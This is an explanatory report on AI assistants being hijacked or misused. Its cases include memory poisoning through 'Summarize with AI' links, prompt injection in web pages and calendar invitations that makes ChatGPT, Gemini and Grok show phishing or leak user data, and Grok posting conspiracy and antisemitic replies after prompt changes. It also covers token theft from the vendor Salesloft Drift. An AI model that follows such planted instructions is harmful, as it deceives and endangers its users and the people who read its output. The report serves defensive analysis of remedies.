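Companies are already trying to influence what assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found businesses using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant lasting preferences in visitors' assistants. Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

Someone reading a company's blog clicks the button to get a summary. The link opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the post and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the company's instruction, it will treat it as something the user wanted. Weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button, they may ask which supplier to choose and get that company's name.

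Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some requests tried to save whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were easy to find and were marketed as improving the chance of appearing in assistants' answers.

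The count measures attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the line or how many answers changed as a result, but it notes that the method worked better on some assistants than others. The true number of attempts is probably higher, because a button on a website may never appear in an email.

For now this is mostly pushy marketing, but a fraudster could plant a recommendation for a fake investment site in the same way. One of the requests promoted a web address easily mistaken for a well-known site's. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the site's comments, which anyone can write.

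Microsoft says its Copilot assistant now blocks known patterns of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete saved memories. Several previously reported tricks no longer worked when Microsoft retested them. Separating instructions from content works well against text hidden in a web page but less well against these links, because they put the planted line in the box where the user normally types, making it look like the user's own request. Asking the user to confirm before saving anything that came from a link would address this more directly.

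Recent experiments suggest that planted memories can last. In a test from *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction about email entered an agent's memory in the first session and was still in the material the agent received before session 20. The agent used a kind of memory that is always included in that material, so the instruction didn't have to match the topic of the conversation to appear there.

Adding records to an assistant's memory makes a planted entry less effective but not harmless. *MemPoison* (2026) tested two memory systems with the models Qwen3-32B and GPT-5. When the number of stored records rose from 50 to 500, the rate at which planted entries corrupted the results fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. Searching the memory in a different way lowered the rate to about 21%. Newer models may do better, and an assistant that stores only a few preferences about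 its user would have too few records to benefit much from this effect of memory size.

### Public lists and private answers

Elmas and colleagues could expose the fake trends without Twitter's help because the list of trending topics was public. Outsiders had archived the list for years, along with a sample of the posts and deletions behind it, and anyone could check the researchers' work. The researchers had to leave out Twitter's personalised trends because only the individual user could see them.

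Like the personalised trends, an assistant's answers vary from user to user. If an assistant recommends a dishonest broker to 10,000 people in separate conversations, each person sees one ordinary-looking answer. A journalist who asks the same question from a new account won't find anything wrong, because the planted preference is in the users' saved memories, not in the model. Volunteers could share their answers and saved memories with researchers, as some people already do with their social media feeds, but they would also be handing over private conversations.

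Users can check their memory settings, but they need a reason to look. A saved line that calls a company reliable may not seem strange to someone who once read its blog. Microsoft advises people to delete any entries they don't remember creating and to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may not help much, because it comes from an assistant that still has the planted memory.

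The operator is much better placed to remove a planted preference because it can search thousands of users' memories for the same sentence and delete it everywhere, much as Google ended the 2017 worm by cancelling one app's access. Security teams can search their own organisation's email and chat for the links, using queries Microsoft has published. Neither method requires anyone to read whole conversations. But outsiders would have to rely on the operator to tell them how many people a planted preference had reached, and Twitter left its trending flaw open for years, even after researchers had documented it publicly.

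## Grok on X: an assistant that posts in public under its own name

Many of Grok's answers are public, so outsiders can check them more easily than those of most assistants. Grok has an app and a website for private conversations, but it also has an account on X. Anyone on X can tag that account in a discussion, and Grok replies publicly in the thread. Other social networks mostly keep their assistants in private chats, as Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) note in *Asking Grok*.

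People often tag Grok to find out whether something is true. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first three months in which users could tag Grok. Users asked Grok to verify a claim in 18% of the exchanges and wanted other information in another 37%. Grok typically answered within three minutes, while Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers on X write and vote on, typically appeared 21 hours after the post they corrected.

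Grok's record as a fact-checker is hard to judge. In a test by Renault and colleagues, described in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts. The professionals agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 59.3%. Grok also gives readers little help in checking its answers. In Wack and Warren's own sample from early 2026, 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

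The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had only 44 views and no likes, so Grok's reach comes from the number of replies it posts and from the few that appear under popular posts. Renault and colleagues counted 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025, or about 6,500 a day. If 18% of all requests were for verification and about half of those were in English, Grok was posting roughly 75,000 replies a day. This estimate is rough because the 1.56 million includes requests to a similar bot from Perplexity and the percentages come from Grok's first months on X. A single edit to the system prompt can affect all those replies.

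### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. The phrase comes from a far-right conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill white farmers. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised such killings, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

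According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, how much a baseball player had earned over his career and what happened in a wrestling match. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologise and then return to the subject of South Africa. Not all the replies endorsed the "white genocide" theory. One that Czopek quotes called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. Even so, someone who had asked about baseball was left with the impression that the claim was seriously debated.

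Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the replies the same day, and other journalists soon reproduced them. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that X then appears to have systematically deleted the replies.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, explained on 15 May that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got around the review that xAI required for changes to the prompt. xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could see and comment on each change. It would add checks to prevent employees from editing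 the prompt without review. A monitoring team would also be on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### Doubts about xAI's account

This was the second such explanation in three months. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had thought the change would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

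Critics noticed that both changes matched Musk's views. He had repeatedly promoted claims of white genocide, and The Decoder argued that Grok's behaviour fitted a pattern of political steering by the company. This evidence is circumstantial, since an employee hoping to please Musk could have made the same edits without being asked. The May change was also clumsy. If xAI's management had wanted to shift readers' opinions about South Africa, it had little to gain from having Grok raise the subject in replies to questions about HBO. This fits xAI's claim that nobody had reviewed the edit.

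xAI didn't say who had made the change, how that person had avoided review or what had happened to them afterwards. The missing details matter because they determine whether this was a hijack at all. If an employee acted alone, it was a hijack by an insider. If the company's leadership wanted the change, the operator was using its own assistant as it liked, and internal review would have been no protection.

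The Decoder also questioned whether the system prompt was the only thing that had changed. In tests in April, Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had removed the February instruction. The company could have retrained the model or adjusted how likely it was to produce certain answers. When someone asked xAI to be open about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." An ordinary model update with no political purpose could have had the same effect, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened by reading a published prompt.

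An edited prompt can also affect answers about subjects that its author never mentioned. On 15 May, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews, because people could manipulate numbers for political reasons. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust. The evidence for that wording is Grok's description of its instructions, which may be inaccurate. By 21 May, Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

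### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's public system prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge, a technology news site, reported the new wording on 7 July.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time that night, xAI released another update. On 8 July, Grok posted that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the best person to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the posts that morning and started to investigate. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies, which puts the shutdown at around 3 p.m. At 75,000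 replies a day, Grok would have posted about 50,000 in that time, most of them presumably harmless because most users weren't asking about Jews or Hitler.

xAI's explanation was that the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Its engineers ran experiments on the wording to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. With these instructions, Grok tended to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused or disagreed.

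This made Grok easy to provoke. It made the remarks about surnames after an account using the name Cindy Steinberg posted a cruel message about children who had died in a Texas flood, and it praised Hitler in answer to a leading question. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The fault began with xAI's own release, so nobody had hijacked Grok at the outset. But for 16 hours, strangers could influence what it said in public by writing the posts around its replies, which is close to prompt injection.

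Musk gave a further explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post). The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had trained partly on posts from X. The two explanations are compatible, because a prompt can bring out only what a model is already able to say. But if Musk was right, removing the old instructions fixed only part of the problem.

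xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new prompt. Grok's account also announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). This sounds like outbound review, although xAI didn't explain how it worked.

### Scam links in Grok's replies

In September 2025, the security company Guardio Labs reported that scammers were using Grok to get around X's advertising rules. X doesn't allow links in posts that advertisers pay to promote. The scammers promoted videos with adult content as bait and hid a link in a part of the post that X apparently didn't scan. They then replied to the post to ask Grok about the video, and Grok answered with the link.

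The links took people to fake CAPTCHA pages (CAPTCHAs test whether a visitor is human), information-stealing malware, and other scams. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025). Each had published hundreds or thousands of similar posts before X suspended it.

The scammers paid for advertisements to reach viewers, and Grok's replies made their links seem trustworthy at no extra cost. A typical Grok reply has 44 views, but these replies appeared under advertisements that could get hundreds of thousands of views. Even if only one viewer in a hundred opened the replies, the link would have reached thousands of people. Nati Tal, who leads Guardio Labs, also pointed out that a link in a post from Grok's "system-trusted" account could rank higher in search engines. Guardio didn't report how many people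 clicked or lost money.

It is debatable whether this counts as a hijack, because the scammers were Grok's users in the narrow sense that they asked the questions. Grok did what a helpful assistant would normally do and told them where a video came from. But the scammers wanted the answer to reach other people reading the thread, and it gave those readers a link that X would not have allowed in the advertisement itself. In a private chat, only the scammers would have seen the link.

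Tal reported the problem to X and heard unofficially that Grok's engineers had received his report, according to Global Current News. X gave no public answer at the time.

Nearly a year later, the security company Adversa AI showed that Grok was still vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. Adversa hid encrypted instructions in web content. Grok decoded and followed them when it processed the content, then leaked the user's name, location and chat history, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026). Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the attack still worked on 20 August 2026, although xAI had known about it since June. The demonstration stole data from a user but did not post anything to others.

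### Sexualised images of real people

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to produce and publish sexualised images of real women and children on an enormous scale. Users asked Grok to alter photographs, and it did so with a feature that X had chosen to offer, so this was misuse rather than a hijack. The episode is still relevant to hijacking because it shows how much harmful material an assistant with a public account can publish before its operator steps in.

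X had some warning, as the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would publicly edit images to remove women's clothes (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

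There are two good estimates of how many were sexualised. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, which is at least 1.8 million images over the nine days, or about 200,000 a day.

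The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok made in the 11 days beginning on 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children. Grok made 4.6 million images in that time, so the sample implies about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

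The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children. Its definition was also broad, covering anyone in underwear or swimwear. Musk has been in a legal dispute with the Center since 2023, but the newspaper's separate analysis also found well over a million sexualised images. Neither method could establish whether the people pictured had consented, so some of the images may have been harmless, though many victims complained publicly.

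On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Grok then ignored most requests to show women in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

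Some governments, including Malaysia's, blocked Grok and later lifted some of the bans after new safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and announced that its staff would test X and Grok using their own accounts.

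Ofcom was still investigating X in October. It had found that some users who hadn't proved their age could see pornography on X. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to focus on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. Ofcom has promised a further update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after the restrictions, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

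The European Commission asked X about the antisemitic posts in September 2025, and on 26 January it opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Act mentioned Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or closely tied to it.

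### Which remedies would have stopped which incident

xAI's three remedies of May 2025 mainly addressed the incident that had just happened. The table compares them with a fourth, checking each reply before it appears.

| Incident | Enforced review of prompt changes | Published prompts | Round-the-clock monitoring | Check on each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation instruction, February 2025 | Probably prevents it | Faster discovery | Little help | Little help |
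| "White genocide", May 2025 | Prevents it if an employee acted alone | Faster discovery | Shortens it | Catches many replies |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Uncertain | Early warning only | Shortens it | Catches most replies |
| Scam links, September 2025 | No effect | No effect | Shortens it | Catches most links |
| Sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | No effect | No effect | Shortens it | Catches most images |

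Review can stop a change that a second person would reject. xAI already required it in May, but someone could get around it. A stronger safeguard would be for the software that loads Grok's prompt to block any version that a second employee hasn't approved. That might not have helped in July, because xAI never described the July update as unauthorised, and a reviewer could easily have missed old instructions arriving through another part of the code. Testing the update on threads full of extremist posts would have been more likely to reveal the problem, and releasing it to a small share of replies first would have limited the damage.

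Publishing the prompt lets outsiders notice a change, as The Verge did the day before the antisemitic posts. But outsiders can't block a release, and the line The Verge reported wasn't among those xAI later blamed. They also have to trust that the public file is the one Grok uses. xAI could assure its own staff of this by having Grok load its prompt only from the public file, but outsiders would need an independent audit to confirm that it did. Publication also makes the instructions easier for attackers to study, but that probably adds little risk, because users had already found the February instruction by asking Grok questions.

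The scam links and the sexualised images didn't depend on any change to the prompt, so X needed limits on what Grok could post. X could have applied its existing advertising rule to Grok's replies and had software remove every link from those under promoted posts. Images are harder to limit because software has to decide what counts as revealing, and people can work around a narrow rule, as Grok's leotard images show. Switching off the editing of photographs of people would have been cruder but much more reliable, though it would also have stopped harmless edits.

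Monitoring can shorten almost any incident, but only if someone is on duty with the authority to switch Grok off. In July, two months after xAI promised a monitoring team, the antisemitic posts continued for hours after the company noticed them. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that the team responsible for preventing Grok's most serious harms had two or three people for most of 2025. The monitoring team may have been separate, but keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week.

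## Salesloft Drift in 2025: one vendor's keys to 700 organisations

xAI runs Grok itself, but many companies rent their assistant from an outside vendor. The vendor usually serves all its customers from one multi-tenant system, which is cheap and lets it fix a fault for everyone at once. But an intruder who gets far enough into the vendor's systems may be able to reach all the customers together.

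Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to possible buyers. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought it in 2024. The Record explains that companies typically connect Drift to other systems to keep track of these conversations. Many connected it to Salesforce, which stores their customer records, and some to email or to Slack, a workplace chat service. Drift held access tokens for these connections, and in 2025 someone stole them. Unlike the Google Docs worm, the thief didn't have to trick each victim into granting access, because Drift's customers had already granted it willingly to a real product.

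### From a code store to the customers' records

The attackers started with Salesloft's GitHub account, according to the company's security notices page, the *Trust Center*. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attackers copied code, added a guest user and looked for passwords and keys that programs use. They then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens. They may have got in with passwords or keys from GitHub, but Salesloft hasn't said how they did it or when they took the tokens. It also didn't explain how they had entered the GitHub account, as CyberScoop pointed out in September.

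The attackers began using the tokens on 8 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google Threat Intelligence's report on the campaign, describes what the attackers did over the next ten days. They counted the records in a company's Salesforce database and exported large numbers of them, including user lists and support cases. Then they searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Support cases are useful for this because people sometimes paste a password into a request for help.

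On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift Email, a separate integration, to open what Google called "a very small number" of mailboxes. They could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the attackers might have had access to one of its mailboxes.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that only 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach had affected them. The number of organisations that lost data is therefore uncertain, but Google's figure gives a fair idea of how many an attacker could reach with one vendor's keys.

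Some of the victims were security companies. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists business contacts, sales account data and basic support cases among the stolen material. The breach didn't affect the company's own products and services, but their strong defences couldn't protect records that Drift had permission to read.

On 14 August, during the thefts, Salesforce made its own assistant, Agentforce, ask a person to confirm certain changes to customers' contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*. This protection against prompt injection couldn't stop the thieves, who were querying the database directly.

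### Five cut-offs in 16 days

Salesloft noticed the problem on 20 August and told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. A week later it had to withdraw that assurance. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's warning that all Drift integrations could be affected to 27 August. Access ended in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
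| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's existing tokens for Salesforce |
| 27 August | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing tool Pardot |
| About 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens and its link to Google Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All Salesloft products |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself, which went offline |

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services. But some customers had connected Drift with API keys, which work like long-lasting passwords between two programs. Salesloft couldn't cancel those, so it asked the customers to cancel them in each connected service.

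### Theft, not spam

The attackers stole data but aren't known to have sent any messages through Drift. Neither Google nor Salesloft has reported false answers in website chats or emails sent from the connected mailboxes. The breach is good evidence that one intruder can collect hundreds of companies' keys, but it isn't an example of a hijacked assistant spreading harmful content.

A hijacker who wanted to send messages could have done so on a large scale. If each of 700 companies had one connected account that could send 100 messages an hour (an invented figure), the hijacker could have sent 140,000 in two hours, all from companies the recipients already dealt with. The database copying went unnoticed for 12 days, but sending messages would have exposed the hijacker much sooner, because thousands of recipients would have started asking about the strange emails the same morning.

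The stolen records could still help someone write convincing messages later. Some affected companies believe the attackers wanted contact and support information for this purpose, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Larsen and colleagues thought passwords and keys were the main target. Either way, a fraudster who has read a customer's open support case can pose as the support team and mention the actual problem.

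### Twitter Counter's permission to post

Eight years earlier, attackers had already used a shared service, Twitter Counter, to send messages. The service tracked people's follower numbers and helped them gain more followers. Kerner (2017) explains in *Third-Party Twitter App Hacked by Turkish Activists to Post Messages* that users gave it a token that allowed it to post for them.

Early on 15 March 2017, swastikas and Turkish hashtags meaning "Nazi Germany" and "Nazi Netherlands" appeared on the accounts of Amnesty International, the European Parliament, Forbes and scores of others. DW's *Pro-Erdogan supporters hack Twitter accounts* (2017) also lists the football club Borussia Dortmund and the former tennis champion Boris Becker. The posts included the words "See you on April 16", the date of a referendum on giving Turkey's president more power. Germany and the Netherlands had largely stopped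 Turkish officials from campaigning there, and the Dutch were voting in their own election on the day of the hack.

Twitter blocked the app, and Twitter Counter admitted it had been hacked and disabled posting on its side. The hijackers had also changed some profile pictures to the Turkish flag, and Naked Security's *Swastikas all over Twitter* reports that Starbucks Argentina's account showed it for longer than most. Naked Security suspected that some victims had forgotten the app still had access, because such permission remains valid long after a person stops using the service.

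Two-factor protection and complex passwords, which one expert told Kerner users needed, would not have stopped these posts, because they came through Twitter Counter's token. It would have been more useful to let people who only wanted follower statistics connect the app without giving it permission to post.

### Spam from companies' help desks

Companies use Zendesk, another multi-tenant service, to answer customers' questions. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that in October 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of emails within a few hours from Zendesk customers such as Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post. Some emails warned of a supposed police investigation and others insulted him.

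The spammers sent the emails without breaking into Zendesk or stealing a key. Some companies let anyone open a support request without proving who they are, and Zendesk then automatically emails a confirmation to whatever address they enter. The spammers entered Krebs's address and put their message in the subject line, which the confirmation repeated. The emails came from the companies' own web domains, so they looked genuine and could pass spam filters.

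Zendesk had rate limits, but the spammers spread their requests across many companies. In a hypothetical case, if 300 companies each sent ten confirmations, recipients would get 3,000 emails in total, but no single company would see anything unusual. Only Zendesk could see the full volume, because it ran the service for all of them.

A larger wave began on 18 January 2026. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* names Dropbox, the games company Riot Games and two Tennessee state departments among the organisations whose systems sent the emails. Some people complained of receiving more than 1,000. The messages contained no known phishing links, malware or scam phone numbers. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) says of the spammers' motive, "we have no idea". Zendesk added monitoring and stricter limits,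 but another wave followed, according to TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users*.

On 26 February Zendesk (2026) announced a different remedy, which it introduced in stages from March to May. A person who submits a request without signing in must now click a link in a verification email before the request becomes active. The company wrote that rate limits help but that verification is more reliable. Spammers can still trigger unwanted verification emails, but the text is fixed, so they can no longer insert their own words. The protection doesn't cover every way of opening a request, and companies can turn it off, though Zendesk has warned that it may turn it back on for those that come under attack.

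The Zendesk waves show how little access a spammer needs when a service automatically writes to strangers. An AI support assistant that replies to any address someone enters has the same weakness, and if it repeats part of the question, the spammer chooses some of the words in the reply. Other spammers have added payloads. *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* (Zorz, October 2026) describes phishing that reached people as order confirmations and sign-up notices from real services.

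### An unwanted colleague in ChatGPT

A flaw in ChatGPT would have let an attacker use a company's connections without stealing a token. OpenAI offers businesses Workspace Agents, which employees can build and connect to their work apps. The security company Zenity found that when an employee clicked a specially made link, ChatGPT's agent builder could create an agent that followed the attacker's instructions, with no request for confirmation. The agent could then use the email, calendar and chat services the employee had already connected to ChatGPT, without having to ask for approval.

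In tests, such an agent could impersonate the employee and send phishing messages to colleagues, which produced more agents under the attacker's control. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the company told OpenAI about the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it within four days, before Zenity made it public on 23 July. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, and it reported no real victims. The flaw had exposed every organisation that used connected Workspace Agents, and OpenAI's single fix protected all of them.

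### What would have limited the Drift breach

**Restricting tokens to approved internet addresses** would probably have made the most difference. A connected service can refuse a token sent from any other address. Salesloft says that all Drift's traffic should have come from a published list of addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attack, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to rented cloud computers. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, the exports that began on 8 August would have failed.

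The attackers might then have tried to work from inside Drift's systems, where it would have been harder to go unnoticed. The main drawback is upkeep, since a connection breaks when the vendor moves to a new machine and nobody updates the list. This control would not have helped against the ChatGPT flaw, because the attacker's agent ran on OpenAI's machines.

**A separate key for each customer** would have changed the earlier step, when the attackers took the tokens from Amazon's cloud. Drift already had different tokens for different customers, but one intruder could collect them in usable form. A vendor can encrypt each customer's tokens with a different key and store the keys elsewhere, so that someone who copies the tokens can't use them without the keys. This makes the system more expensive to run and more likely to fail. Drift's software would also still have to decrypt a token to use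 it, so an attacker who controlled the software could decrypt it too. But decrypting hundreds of tokens one after another would give the vendor a chance to notice.

**Short-lived tokens** help only if a thief can't renew them. OAuth services often issue an access token that expires quickly, along with a refresh token that the app uses to get new access tokens. The Drift attackers stole both kinds. If the refresh tokens had expired after, say, a week, any stolen before August would have been useless by 8 August. But nobody outside the investigation knows when the attackers took them, and they could have returned for new ones while they still had access. Customers would also have to reconnect Drift every week or lose the connection.

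**Permission to read without permission to send** would have prevented attackers from sending through the stolen connections of Twitter Counter's users or with the Drift Email tokens, but not the thefts of 8 to 18 August, which only required reading. Drift has to send some messages to work, so the vendor would need to keep a separate token for sending and guard it more closely. Narrower reading rights would have reduced the theft. A sales assistant may need to look up one visitor's record, but it rarely needs to export thousands of support cases. The drawback is that some features stop working or the customer has to approve more requests.

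**One-step revocation** worked well for Salesforce, where Drift's tokens stopped working on the day Salesloft noticed the attack. The attack had gone undetected for 12 days by then, and faster revocation can't fix that. Revoking the tokens for every integration at once would have cut off the Drift Email tokens on 20 August, about eight days sooner. The benefit might have been small, since the only known misuse of those tokens was on 9 August, but nobody could have known that at the time.

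Shutting off a service also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, although Mandiant found no sign that the attackers had done more than look around Salesloft's main application. Salesloft's customers had no connection to Salesforce until 7 September, when Salesforce restored it for every product except Drift, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products. Drift's customers had no chat assistant on their websites for 11 days.

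## ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025 and 2026: phishing shown to users and sent to their contacts

Researchers have shown that an attacker can make ChatGPT or Gemini deliver phishing by writing text that the assistant will read. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, whereas the Drift attackers spent months inside Salesloft's systems before they used its customers' connections. Most of these demonstrations targeted the assistant's own user, but in one, OpenAI's Atlas browser sent a phishing message to all of its user's WhatsApp contacts.

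### Fake alerts in a summary

In May 2026 the security company Permiso showed that a web page could make ChatGPT display phishing to anyone who asked for a summary of the page. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* that an attacker could fill the summary with phishing links, fake warnings, malicious QR codes and tracking pixels, which are tiny images that let the attacker detect when a browser loads them. Some of the fake warnings looked like security alerts from OpenAI.

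For the attack to work, the model had to include the attacker's material in its summary, which is ordinary prompt injection, and the ChatGPT website then had to display it. Language models often format their answers in Markdown, a notation that marks text as a heading, a link or an image, and the website converts it into the formatted answer the user sees. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), the website trusted links and images from the summarised page, so it made the links clickable and fetched the images automatically. Fetching an image could also reveal the user's IP address and the time of the visit, according to PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher*.

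OpenAI could train the model to leave such material out, but some attempts would get past a judgement-based safeguard like that. The display step is ordinary program code, so OpenAI could add a coded limit there, for instance by showing any link from a summarised page as plain text with its full address. But people often want working links, and a summary of a list of hotels is less useful without them.

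Permiso told OpenAI about the problem in late April. OpenAI answered the first report with "Not Reproducible", according to Ofonagoro, and had not confirmed a fix when Permiso published its findings on 29 May. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says that the news site The Register reproduced the attack the same day.

The attack reaches only people who ask ChatGPT about a page that contains the attacker's text. In a hypothetical case where 100,000 people visit the page and 1% ask for a summary, 1,000 people see the fake alert. If 1% of those fall for it, the attacker has ten victims. A spammer would need a much more popular page, or many pages, to match an ordinary email campaign.

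### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Emails and calendar invitations let an attacker choose the victim. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's website, its phone app and Google Assistant, including the one that used an invitation to stream someone's camera over Zoom. Others produced spam, phishing and disinformation, stole emails, or opened the windows and switched on the boiler in the user's home. Each attack began when the user asked Gemini something routine, such as what meetings were coming up. The researchers used only their own accounts.

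The researchers adapted their method for rating these threats from a car security standard. They score an attack's likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: the equipment it needs, the expertise it needs, how often an opportunity comes up, what the attacker must know beforehand, how long the preparation takes and what the victim has to do. For example, an attack scores 3 on four of these factors if a beginner can prepare it in a few hours on a laptop and send it at any time. It scores 2 on the other two if the attacker needs the victim's email address and the victim has to ask Gemini about recent emails. The average is about 2.7, which counts as "very likely".

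An attack's impact score is its highest score for financial, operational, safety or privacy damage. A fraud that costs the user $500 has a "moderate" impact, and a very likely attack with a moderate impact is a "high" risk. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as at least high risk.

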